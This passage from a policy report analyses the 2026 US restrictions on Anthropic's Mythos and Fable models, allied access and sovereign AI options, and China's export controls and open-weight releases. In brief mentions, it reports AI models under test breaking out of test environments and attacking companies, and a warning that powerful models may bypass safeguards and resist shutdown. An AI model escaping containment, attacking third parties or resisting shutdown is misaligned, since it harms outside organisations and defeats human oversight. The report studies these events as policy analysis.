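Under the directive, Australian intelligence officers in Canberra were foreign persons, and so were Australian engineers on work visas in California, even those who worked for Anthropic. Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* reports that Australia's security agencies and the defenders of its critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos along with everyone else.

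It is unclear why the Australians were affected, since they had Mythos Preview and the directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They may have moved to Mythos 5, or Anthropic may have suspended the whole programme for foreigners. An American official said that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos altogether because their permission came through Glasswing, which fits a suspension of the whole programme.

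Private users lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies that had built the models into their work were interrupted in the middle of tasks, usually with no contractual claim against anyone. Buying Claude through Amazon or Google instead of from Anthropic made no difference, because the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the model.

On 22 June, the Five Eyes governments warned company boards to make sure their defences would work under pressure, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were still offline that day, so the US was urging its closest partners to hurry while withholding one of the best tools for strengthening those defences.

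Allied governments were polite in public. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-defence agency, said it remained committed to its long collaboration with the US, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. This doesn't show that the agency was content, because it depends on American intelligence every day and has little to gain from complaining to a reporter. The French president was blunter, warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

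People outside government said much the same. Prins Ralston, interim chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, called for stronger AI skills and capability at home, but accepted that the security concerns could be legitimate. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) found that foreign reaction focused more on the precedent than on Fable itself. It also reports that more than 100 security experts asked Washington in an open letter to lift the ban because it could weaken defenders.

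At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a framework that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, particularly for cybersecurity. Allied access was still unsettled when NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Just before the NATO summit, Stanciuc, citing Politico, expected access to barely feature on the official agenda, although American control over the models gave President Trump unusual leverage. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that NATO had to adapt, and that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Meanwhile, European governments were asking for access and building their own defence AI.

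By November the allies' best-known advocate in Congress was Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had criticised the secrecy of the June approvals. She said the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes partners and that Australia should get priority access to the best American tools, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a rewrite of an Australian newspaper report. She also wants a unified "Western stack" of software.

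Priority would move Australia to the front of the queue for a new model, which matters a good deal when a delay lasts three months, but it would not protect Australia against losing access. On 12 June, a country with priority would have lost access within hours like everybody else.

### Whether to let allies in

The first argument for including allies is that their networks are connected. An intruder who breaks into one member's part of a NATO system may be able to read what the others put there. OpenAI's cyber plan proposed adding "allied democratic partners" over time because cyber threats cross borders, according to Cyber Security News. OpenAI also argued in April that it was wrong to restrict such systems to a small group of approved partners. Part of its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), was that attackers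 can do real harm with mid-tier models. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in wider access.

Allies also help find flaws. American companies that use MikroTik routers benefited from the Polish team's work. Each allied agency has its own specialists and its own reasons to examine code that no American partner would choose to look at. This is a good argument for daily use, but only if the ally reports what it finds. An allied intelligence service could keep a flaw secret for its own spying, as the NSA could.

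Restricting access also risks driving allies to other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that imposing restrictions through a letter that gives no reasons pushes users towards rival ecosystems. A NATO cyber agency is unlikely to send its code to a company in Beijing, but it might well download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Hospitals and small businesses are probably more likely to use a Chinese model, because they have less money and fewer reservations about using one.

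Opponents of inclusion worry first about leaks, since each additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. David Wroe, an Australian who directs AI security at Good Ancestors, argues for access, but he told the newspaper he understood why American companies and officials were careful, given how powerful the tools were becoming.

The developer can reduce this risk by monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones. The leak argument is weak for the Five Eyes, since the US already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with them. If it trusts Australia with that intelligence, it is hard to see why a monitored login would be too dangerous. Concern about leaks is more reasonable for 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them private companies with no history of sharing intelligence with the US. A national agency also deserves special care because it may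 hold a list of flaws in an entire government's systems.

The other objection is that the US would lose leverage. While access remains a favour, it can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a deal for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski expect dependent states to face similar demands for access to models.

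They answer the leverage argument with the example of satellite navigation. The US used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Because Washington might one day cut them off, Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally for decades, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo).

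The comparison is good evidence that reassurance alone does not satisfy allies, but it weakens Woodward and Rogoyski's argument in one respect. Europe could afford Galileo, whereas they argue that almost no country can afford a frontier model, so American leverage might last longer with AI than it did with GPS. The supply of open-weight models shortens that period by giving allies a second-best alternative at a small fraction of the price.

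These arguments support letting the cyber agencies of close allies use the models every day. The agencies can share their findings in return, and Washington already trusts them with more sensitive secrets. Offering them only a test makes less sense, because they would mostly learn how much damage Mythos could do to their networks, without having a model to help fix them.

### Why most states cannot build their own

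Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence, and that the state where the developer is based can withdraw that access. They say this differs from relying on an ordinary unreliable supplier in three ways. A government can cut off access within days, faster than any customer can buy a replacement. It can restore access only to friends or to those who accept its terms. Losing access also weakens a state without weakening its attackers, who can still use open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts.

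China has the same power over its own companies. Beijing could stop them from publishing future models, for instance if somebody used one against Chinese interests. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from one or the other.

The obvious answer to losing access is sovereign capability, the ability to run, adapt or train AI without another state's permission. Training is the expensive part. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's efforts, draws about 5 megawatts.

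Repeating somebody else's old achievement gets cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. That is a fall of about 2.8 times a year. Consider a country that can afford to match the leaders today and keeps its training budget fixed. After t years it can afford the model that the leaders trained in year s, where

3.5^s = 2.8^(t − s)

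The left side is how many times more expensive that model was than today's, and the right side is the factor by which its cost has since fallen. Taking logarithms gives s ≈ 0.45t. After four years the country would be building the model the leaders had after 1.8 years, so it would be 2.2 years behind and falling further behind. Cheaper chips would shorten the lag, but the calculation assumes the leaders' methods become public and leaves out the cost of skilled staff.

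AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A country on a fixed budget would therefore soon be better off downloading an open-weight model than training its own, at least while someone keeps publishing them.

National programmes mostly support the pessimistic view. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner and four fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still use American chips.

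The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre, which has about 550,000. India is spending on applying AI rather than on scale. It supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages, for health and education, though it still depends on foreign capital and chips. Japan invests in a few domestic models as a fallback.

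The June cut-off may have been an aberration, since Fable 5 came back in under three weeks. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The evidence since then is mixed. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6 in June, but by November ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and NATO was using OpenAI's models on a large scale. Even a state that thinks another cut-off unlikely has reason to prepare for one if doing so takes few resources.

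Woodward and Rogoyski point out that export controls on software can fail slowly. A state locked out for a year while models improve quickly would suffer during that year, even if it eventually got everything. Their point responds to a different objection, that such controls always fail. They accept that when the US tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, academic papers and free software spread it anyway.

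### Guarantees and second suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want states to combine several partial protections. The first is negotiated guarantees, modelled on the agreements countries make over energy and military supplies. An ally would ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for its defenders and a remedy if access stops.

The American government has published terms of this kind before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access to AI chips and models. Allies in the middle tier were annoyed, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. But each country could at least see in advance which tier it was in.

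A guarantee costs little money, but a government has to offer something in return. The Netherlands has ASML, which leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which dominates chip manufacturing. Most countries have nothing comparable and would do better to bargain as a group. Australia may gain something to offer, since Head Topics reports that Anthropic is considering it as a second location for training data centres. Wroe also wants the US to build in other trusted countries. A data centre in Australia would strengthen Canberra's negotiating position, but it would not give Australia control, because an American order would bind Anthropic wherever its machines were.

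A state can break any guarantee of access it gives. An emergency order overrides a private contract, so no developer can promise that its government will allow access to continue. Even so, a modest guarantee, such as 30 days' notice of withdrawal, could be useful. The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so if allied agencies had been entitled to 30 days' notice, Commerce would have lifted the controls before the notice ran out.

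Buying from two developers is the simplest protection that doesn't rely on anyone's promise. It would have worked in June, because the directive covered only Anthropic's models and Japan's banks also had OpenAI's. It costs more, and staff have to learn two systems. Two American suppliers also offer no protection against an order that covers both. Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer suppliers in different producing states, which in practice means one in the US and one in China. That arrangement may suit a retailer, but it is close to useless for a NATO cyber agency.

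### Running a model at home

A state that cannot train a frontier model can still run a trained one (called inference) in data centres under its own law. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They insist that the state store its own copy of the model's weights, because a foreign government can close a download site or a hosted service as easily as it cut off access to Mythos.

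The machines are expensive. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. That is more than a single chip can hold, and the model's developer recommends using at least 64 chips. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the large clusters, 64 chips would cost $2–3 million. A small buyer would pay more per chip, and a government would need many such sets, plus staff and spare capacity, to protect hospitals and power companies as well as ministries.

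The model on those machines will usually be open-weight, because closed developers seldom hand over their weights. No government can switch off a copy already in another country's data centre. For a few million dollars more, the country can also fine-tune the model (train it further on the country's own material) to handle a national language or a particular field.

Open weights have their own drawbacks. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and a security agency may hesitate to trust a model without knowing how the developer trained it. The supply could also end if Beijing stops publication, or if Washington, which in July was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, makes it hard for allied companies to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the same foreign government could then control both an ally's main supply and its backup.

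Such a model would probably give partial protection. Sorting through system logs, deciding which patches matter most and reviewing ordinary code do not need a top model. Building exploits to prove that a flaw is serious might need one, and in July Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at that. Woodward and Rogoyski call a lagging capability "a floor, not parity", which seems right. They also recommend regular drills in which an organisation switches its critical work from the hosted model to the local one, since an untested backup may fail when it is needed.

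The US gives its own agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. This makes it awkward for the US to tell allies not to worry about losing access.

### Pooling, people and basic security

Small countries can share computers that none could afford alone, as with the EU's gigafactories and a supercomputer in India that the Emirates financed and American companies supplied with chips. Members split the bill, but the European project still costs billions, and industrial electricity in Europe costs about twice as much as in the US. Deciding whose work goes first when every member is under attack at once is harder. Partners would need to settle that beforehand, but Woodward and Rogoyski say only that such arrangements need negotiated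 governance.

A country also needs people who can judge, adapt and run its models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and training would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Without those people, an ally can't tell whether its backup model is good enough or whether a supplier's claims are true. Britain gets much of this expertise from its AI Security Institute, whose reports also help other allies. The risk is that a country pays to train experts who then leave for better salaries and more computing power in California. That risk may be smaller than it was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017.

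Basic security is the cheapest defence, and Woodward and Rogoyski would put it ahead of any spending on training models. It means installing patches promptly, changing default passwords, limiting what each account can reach and watching for intruders. A country can do all of this without anyone's permission. They argue that AI has not yet given attackers a way into organisations that do the basics well.

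AISI's December test makes that claim harder to defend, because GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network, although nobody was monitoring the alarms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported in March that AI attackers were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If that is still true of newer models, a country with a small budget should probably spend more of it on staff who respond to alarms at night, and should not expect patches and passwords alone to keep a capable model out.

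## How rival states responded

A state whose companies cannot buy a restricted model can try to catch up, impose its own controls, or negotiate. It can also encourage its developers to release models openly and win the users that the restricted programme turned away.

Chinese actors responded in all four ways between July and December 2026, though they may not have coordinated. The start-up Moonshot AI built a strong model and promised to give it away. President Xi Jinping praised openness and later agreed to talks, the Commerce Ministry drafted export controls, and the developer DeepSeek wrote conditions for withholding its own weights. The dates and details only partly support reading these moves as one strategy and as a reply to the June directive and Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned firms.

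### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Within a day, Kimi K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). On 17 July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how fast AI was advancing.

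The joint test that UK AISI and CAISI published a week later is the best evidence of how far Moonshot had caught up in hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on about 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain Kimi K3's result, because a model with just a 10% chance on each flaw would fail all 41 only about once in 75 tries (0.9^41 ≈ 0.013).

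Kimi K3 did better on AISI's 32-step corporate network, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, though it was still far behind the American leaders. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which shows that a model intended for free download can do so. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

The testers called the assessment preliminary and gave several caveats. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall rating of Kimi K3's cyber skill rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' ratings. The simulated network also contained an attack path that its designers had deliberately included.

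Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attempted attacks. The testers had switched off the American developer's filters, so Kimi K3 could be more useful to a criminal who cannot get past those filters, despite its lower scores.

The security company Irregular reached a similar view of Kimi K3's skill. In the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model was much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On FrontierCyber, a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solutions.

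These results count against a complaint that some Americans made at the time. *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, argued that the Trump administration had imposed hurdles on Anthropic and OpenAI while Chinese developers gave away models that were "approximately as 'dangerous'". That comparison was roughly right for simple intrusions into weak networks but wrong for developing exploits, the skill for which Anthropic's models stood out most.

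The essay suggested that open models might keep improving until American precautions became pointless, or that China might also become reluctant to release its models openly once they were truly dangerous. By the autumn there were signs of this reluctance in China.

### The September dialogue

Z.ai began a restricted release of GLM-5.3 in August. By the end of the month, it had reviewed the model's security, warned organisations about flaws in their systems and ended the restricted release by publishing the weights.

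The US and China began talking about AI in September. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear what, if anything, it produced.

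An incident channel is a modest but sensible thing for the two countries to agree on after the summer's break-ins by models under test. If a model being tested in one country breaks into a company in the other, the second country's government will want to know quickly that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. Each side can give this warning without revealing how its models work or letting anyone use them.

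For the same reason, the channel does not help a Chinese software company that wants to search its code with Mythos. A dialogue could cover access to the model, but Washington would have to give up an advantage it had just worked to protect. Beijing could offer limits on open-weight models in return, but it has a reason to wait, because those limits would be worth more to Washington as the models improved.

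Three weeks after the announcement, the Chinese government proposed its own controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors saw them as a sign that steadier relations with the West would not stop Beijing from acting, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

### What Announcement 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to it. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

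The bans cover the most sensitive uses. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists the core technology of large models trained on key national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson also describe a ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The licence requirements cover advanced chip design and, most importantly for foreign users, the strongest general-purpose models.

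ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter whose writers spent three days on the draft, gives the closest reading of the rules for those models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture design, and methods for speeding up training or use. On this reading, the rules apply to a model that crosses any one of three thresholds:

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
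- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is "globally leading", which a note in the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten.

No Chinese model had crossed the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had crossed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

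The two numbers differ so much in effect because many Chinese developers save computing power by building "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. One of the four models is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time. Alibaba could train it on about 175 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26 operations, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. ChinaTalk points out that a rule based only on computing power would miss such models. However, a developer could also avoid the parameter rule by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

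The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. It counts public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and customer usage, but does not specify whose rankings count. A cheap model far behind the frontier could qualify because it is popular.

The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, combines the conditions differently. It reports that the restrictions apply to models that were trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Chinese regulators use "important data" to mean information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The report's wording leaves some doubt about whether the data condition also applies to highly ranked models.

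| Example | ChinaTalk's reading | The Straits Times' reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 trillion parameters, no important data, outside every top ten | Needs a licence | Needs no licence |
| 1 trillion parameters, no important data, in the top ten for usage | Needs a licence | Unclear |
| 2.5 trillion parameters, trained on important data | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

If the data condition applies, a company could publish a very large model without a licence by keeping important data out of its training. Without that condition, nearly every future flagship model would need a licence. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

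### Copies, not conversations

The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies may still let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an online service. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, though a company that owns the machines might get a licence automatically. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, so it would apparently need an ordinary licence to offer a restricted one there.

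China's draft controls who receives a copy of a model but doesn't restrict foreigners' use of hosted models. This is almost the reverse of the June directive, which restricted such use. The Chinese approach fits the ordinary meaning of an export more easily, and it keeps foreign customers paying. But it makes them dependent in the same way as Anthropic's customers, because Beijing could later withdraw the exemption.

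The draft does not ban open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, so the weights of older models can keep circulating. The government has also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Once the rules are final, a developer might get a licence for a new model automatically, but the ministry would know about the release in advance and could end automatic licensing for such releases.

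One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including deals already under way. They must register if they transfer ownership of the technology or license it abroad, or if they let a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it. The ministry can add other cases. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim duty like this.

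The rule on foreign control has a precedent. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, regulators could treat such a sale as an export, wherever the company was based.

It is less clear whether publishing weights triggers registration. Exporters are asked on the form to explain exports made without a contract, which may well mean open releases, but companies have to judge for themselves whether to register. The ministries allowed a month for comments on the catalogue. Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft on 17 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have finalised it since.

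### Models with weaker hacking skills

By then Chinese developers were already changing what they released. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent Alibaba models are also weaker at cyber offense and better at defense. Alibaba went further with the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series by not publishing the weights.

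Developers had practical reasons for concern. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at AISI, although unlike the American models, it did not go on to attack other companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous.

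Leaving hacking material out of training suits an open-weight model better than adding filters, because people who download the model can run it without them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Someone with the right material could train the missing skill back in, and any model that programs well will probably keep some of it. Ding and Anderson give no test results showing how much weaker the new models are at hacking.

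### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek set out the most detailed Chinese conditions for withholding weights. On 3 December it published a 12-page summary of its policy on four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026), an article from the technology site Zhidongxi.

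DeepSeek asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It assesses models it hosts separately from weights it publishes. Before publishing weights, it tests the model without the safeguards of its online service, then assigns the model one of three levels for each risk.

| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
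|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | A "red-line" analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | None unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek says it will not cross certain red lines, or levels of danger. It takes these from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The framework covers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and what the model would enable them to do.

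A model's level depends on other developers' models, so it can fall even though the model is as dangerous as before. Suppose DeepSeek's next model is slightly better at hacking than the best open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and needs only an ordinary evaluation. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves less when people can download a better one. But if every developer followed the same rule, each could justify its release by pointing to the others. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as what it adds on its own.

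The frontier level raises a similar difficulty. Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes it as the level of frontier models offered through controlled channels. If that includes Mythos, which DeepSeek can't buy, DeepSeek has to compare its model with published scores. A large advance by a restricted American model would also raise the threshold for DeepSeek's strictest condition.

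DeepSeek's promise depends heavily on the company's own judgement. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts only when needed. DeepSeek need only document the safety margin for an L3 release internally. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. But DeepSeek did commission Concordia AI to assess one of its models independently, and the results came out in November.

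DeepSeek also repeated that it remains committed to open weights, then removed the document from its website. The news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed on 4 December that the policy was gone, a day after it appeared, and worked from copies that users had saved. Its report, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the policy, or may have disliked headlines saying it would stop publishing weights. Until DeepSeek posts the policy again, nobody outside the company can be sure that it follows it.

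### Did American restrictions cause this?

Chinese developers were publishing model weights long before Mythos, so open release doesn't fit the simplest causal account, in which Washington and Anthropic shut China out and China responded by building its own models, releasing them openly, and then restricting access to its technology. Webster (2026) recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have speculated that Beijing would stop open releases ever since DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, but the releases have continued.

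Chinese developers had commercial reasons to release their models openly. They were behind their American competitors, and ChinaTalk credits openness with winning them trust, users and a recognised brand, at the cost of revenue. Restricted release may have made this existing strategy more rewarding, since companies that could not get Mythos had more reason to look elsewhere.

AISI also found that open-weight models were already closing the gap on cyber tasks before April. A hundred days is very little time to plan, train and release such a large model, so Moonshot had almost certainly started on Kimi K3 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Exclusion might have persuaded Chinese companies or officials to spend more on the next model, but Kimi K3 can't be evidence of that.

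The export controls are a better candidate because they came after the June directive. But the Commerce Ministry has revised its catalogue regularly since 2001, mostly adding technologies in which China leads. Recent additions include ways of processing rare earths and making magnets. In July 2025 it added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation from Georgetown University, describes this as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them. The October draft also includes solar cells, which fit this pattern and are unrelated to Mythos.

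AI models fit it less well, because the best Chinese ones were still behind. Beijing may expect to lead soon, or at least value what it has. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific, thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models as strategic assets as they close the gap in cyber skills. If he is right, China's own progress explains the controls, and Beijing might have imposed them even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone.

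China has used the catalogue against Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business. It is quite possible that the October draft is also a reaction to American pressure, but its details don't look much like retaliation for the June directive. The obvious retaliation would have been to stop Americans from using Chinese models online, and the draft specifically permits such use. The ministry says the rules target no particular country, but it would probably say so even if they did.

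American policy did influence the design. The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. In Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan defended the revision partly by complaining that some countries restrict China's research and force it to transfer technology. His complaint fits years of American chip controls better than the few weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable.

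There is more evidence for Beijing's own security fears. The ministry said criminals or other hostile groups might use AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Officials everywhere give such reasons, but the draft also restricts some training data and technology for China's minority languages. Those restrictions make sense for a government worried about domestic security and are hard to explain as a response to Anthropic. In early November an official at China's economic planning agency said the country would build security measures into AI development.

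A less certain sign comes from *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on a Bulgarian news site. It reports that in September a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6% of the 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. If those figures are right, Chinese developers had a lot of room to become more careful for reasons of their own.

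The developers' self-imposed limits have several possible causes, which are hard to separate. Ding and Anderson link the weaker hacking skills to the Commerce Ministry's draft, which would make Beijing the main influence. Selling abroad gives the companies another motive, because Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and a model known for hacking would be easy to ban. If so, American policy mattered because the companies feared losing customers, rather than because of the loss of Mythos. Alibaba may simply want people to pay for its best Qwen model. DeepSeek might also have wanted to look responsible, since it published its policy two days after OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they would slow down to work on safety.

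Z.ai's August release is the closest thing to a direct copy of Project Glasswing. It is evidence that an American practice spread to China, but Z.ai may have copied the practice because it seemed a good idea, since a developer worried about criminals would do the same. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai soon published the model's weights.

American restrictions therefore probably affected the form of some Chinese moves and perhaps their timing. Better evidence is needed to show that they caused the moves, such as an official document from before October that gives the June directive as a reason for the new controls. A sudden increase in state funding for cyber-capable models after April would also help, if it wasn't planned before then.

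### Russia

Little is known about how Russia has responded. Woodward and Rogoyski treat only the United States and China as producers of frontier models, which puts Russia among the countries that depend on others for them. Russian firms were also outside Glasswing. Russia has no well-known policy, but it may have responded in secret, since an intelligence service that had obtained or adapted a strong model would have good reason to hide it.

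Russia's easiest option is to download Chinese weights, which requires no approval as long as Chinese developers keep publishing them. If they stop, Russia would have to negotiate with Beijing. The October draft makes no public exception for friendly countries, so a Russian agency that wanted a private copy of a covered model would need a Chinese export licence.
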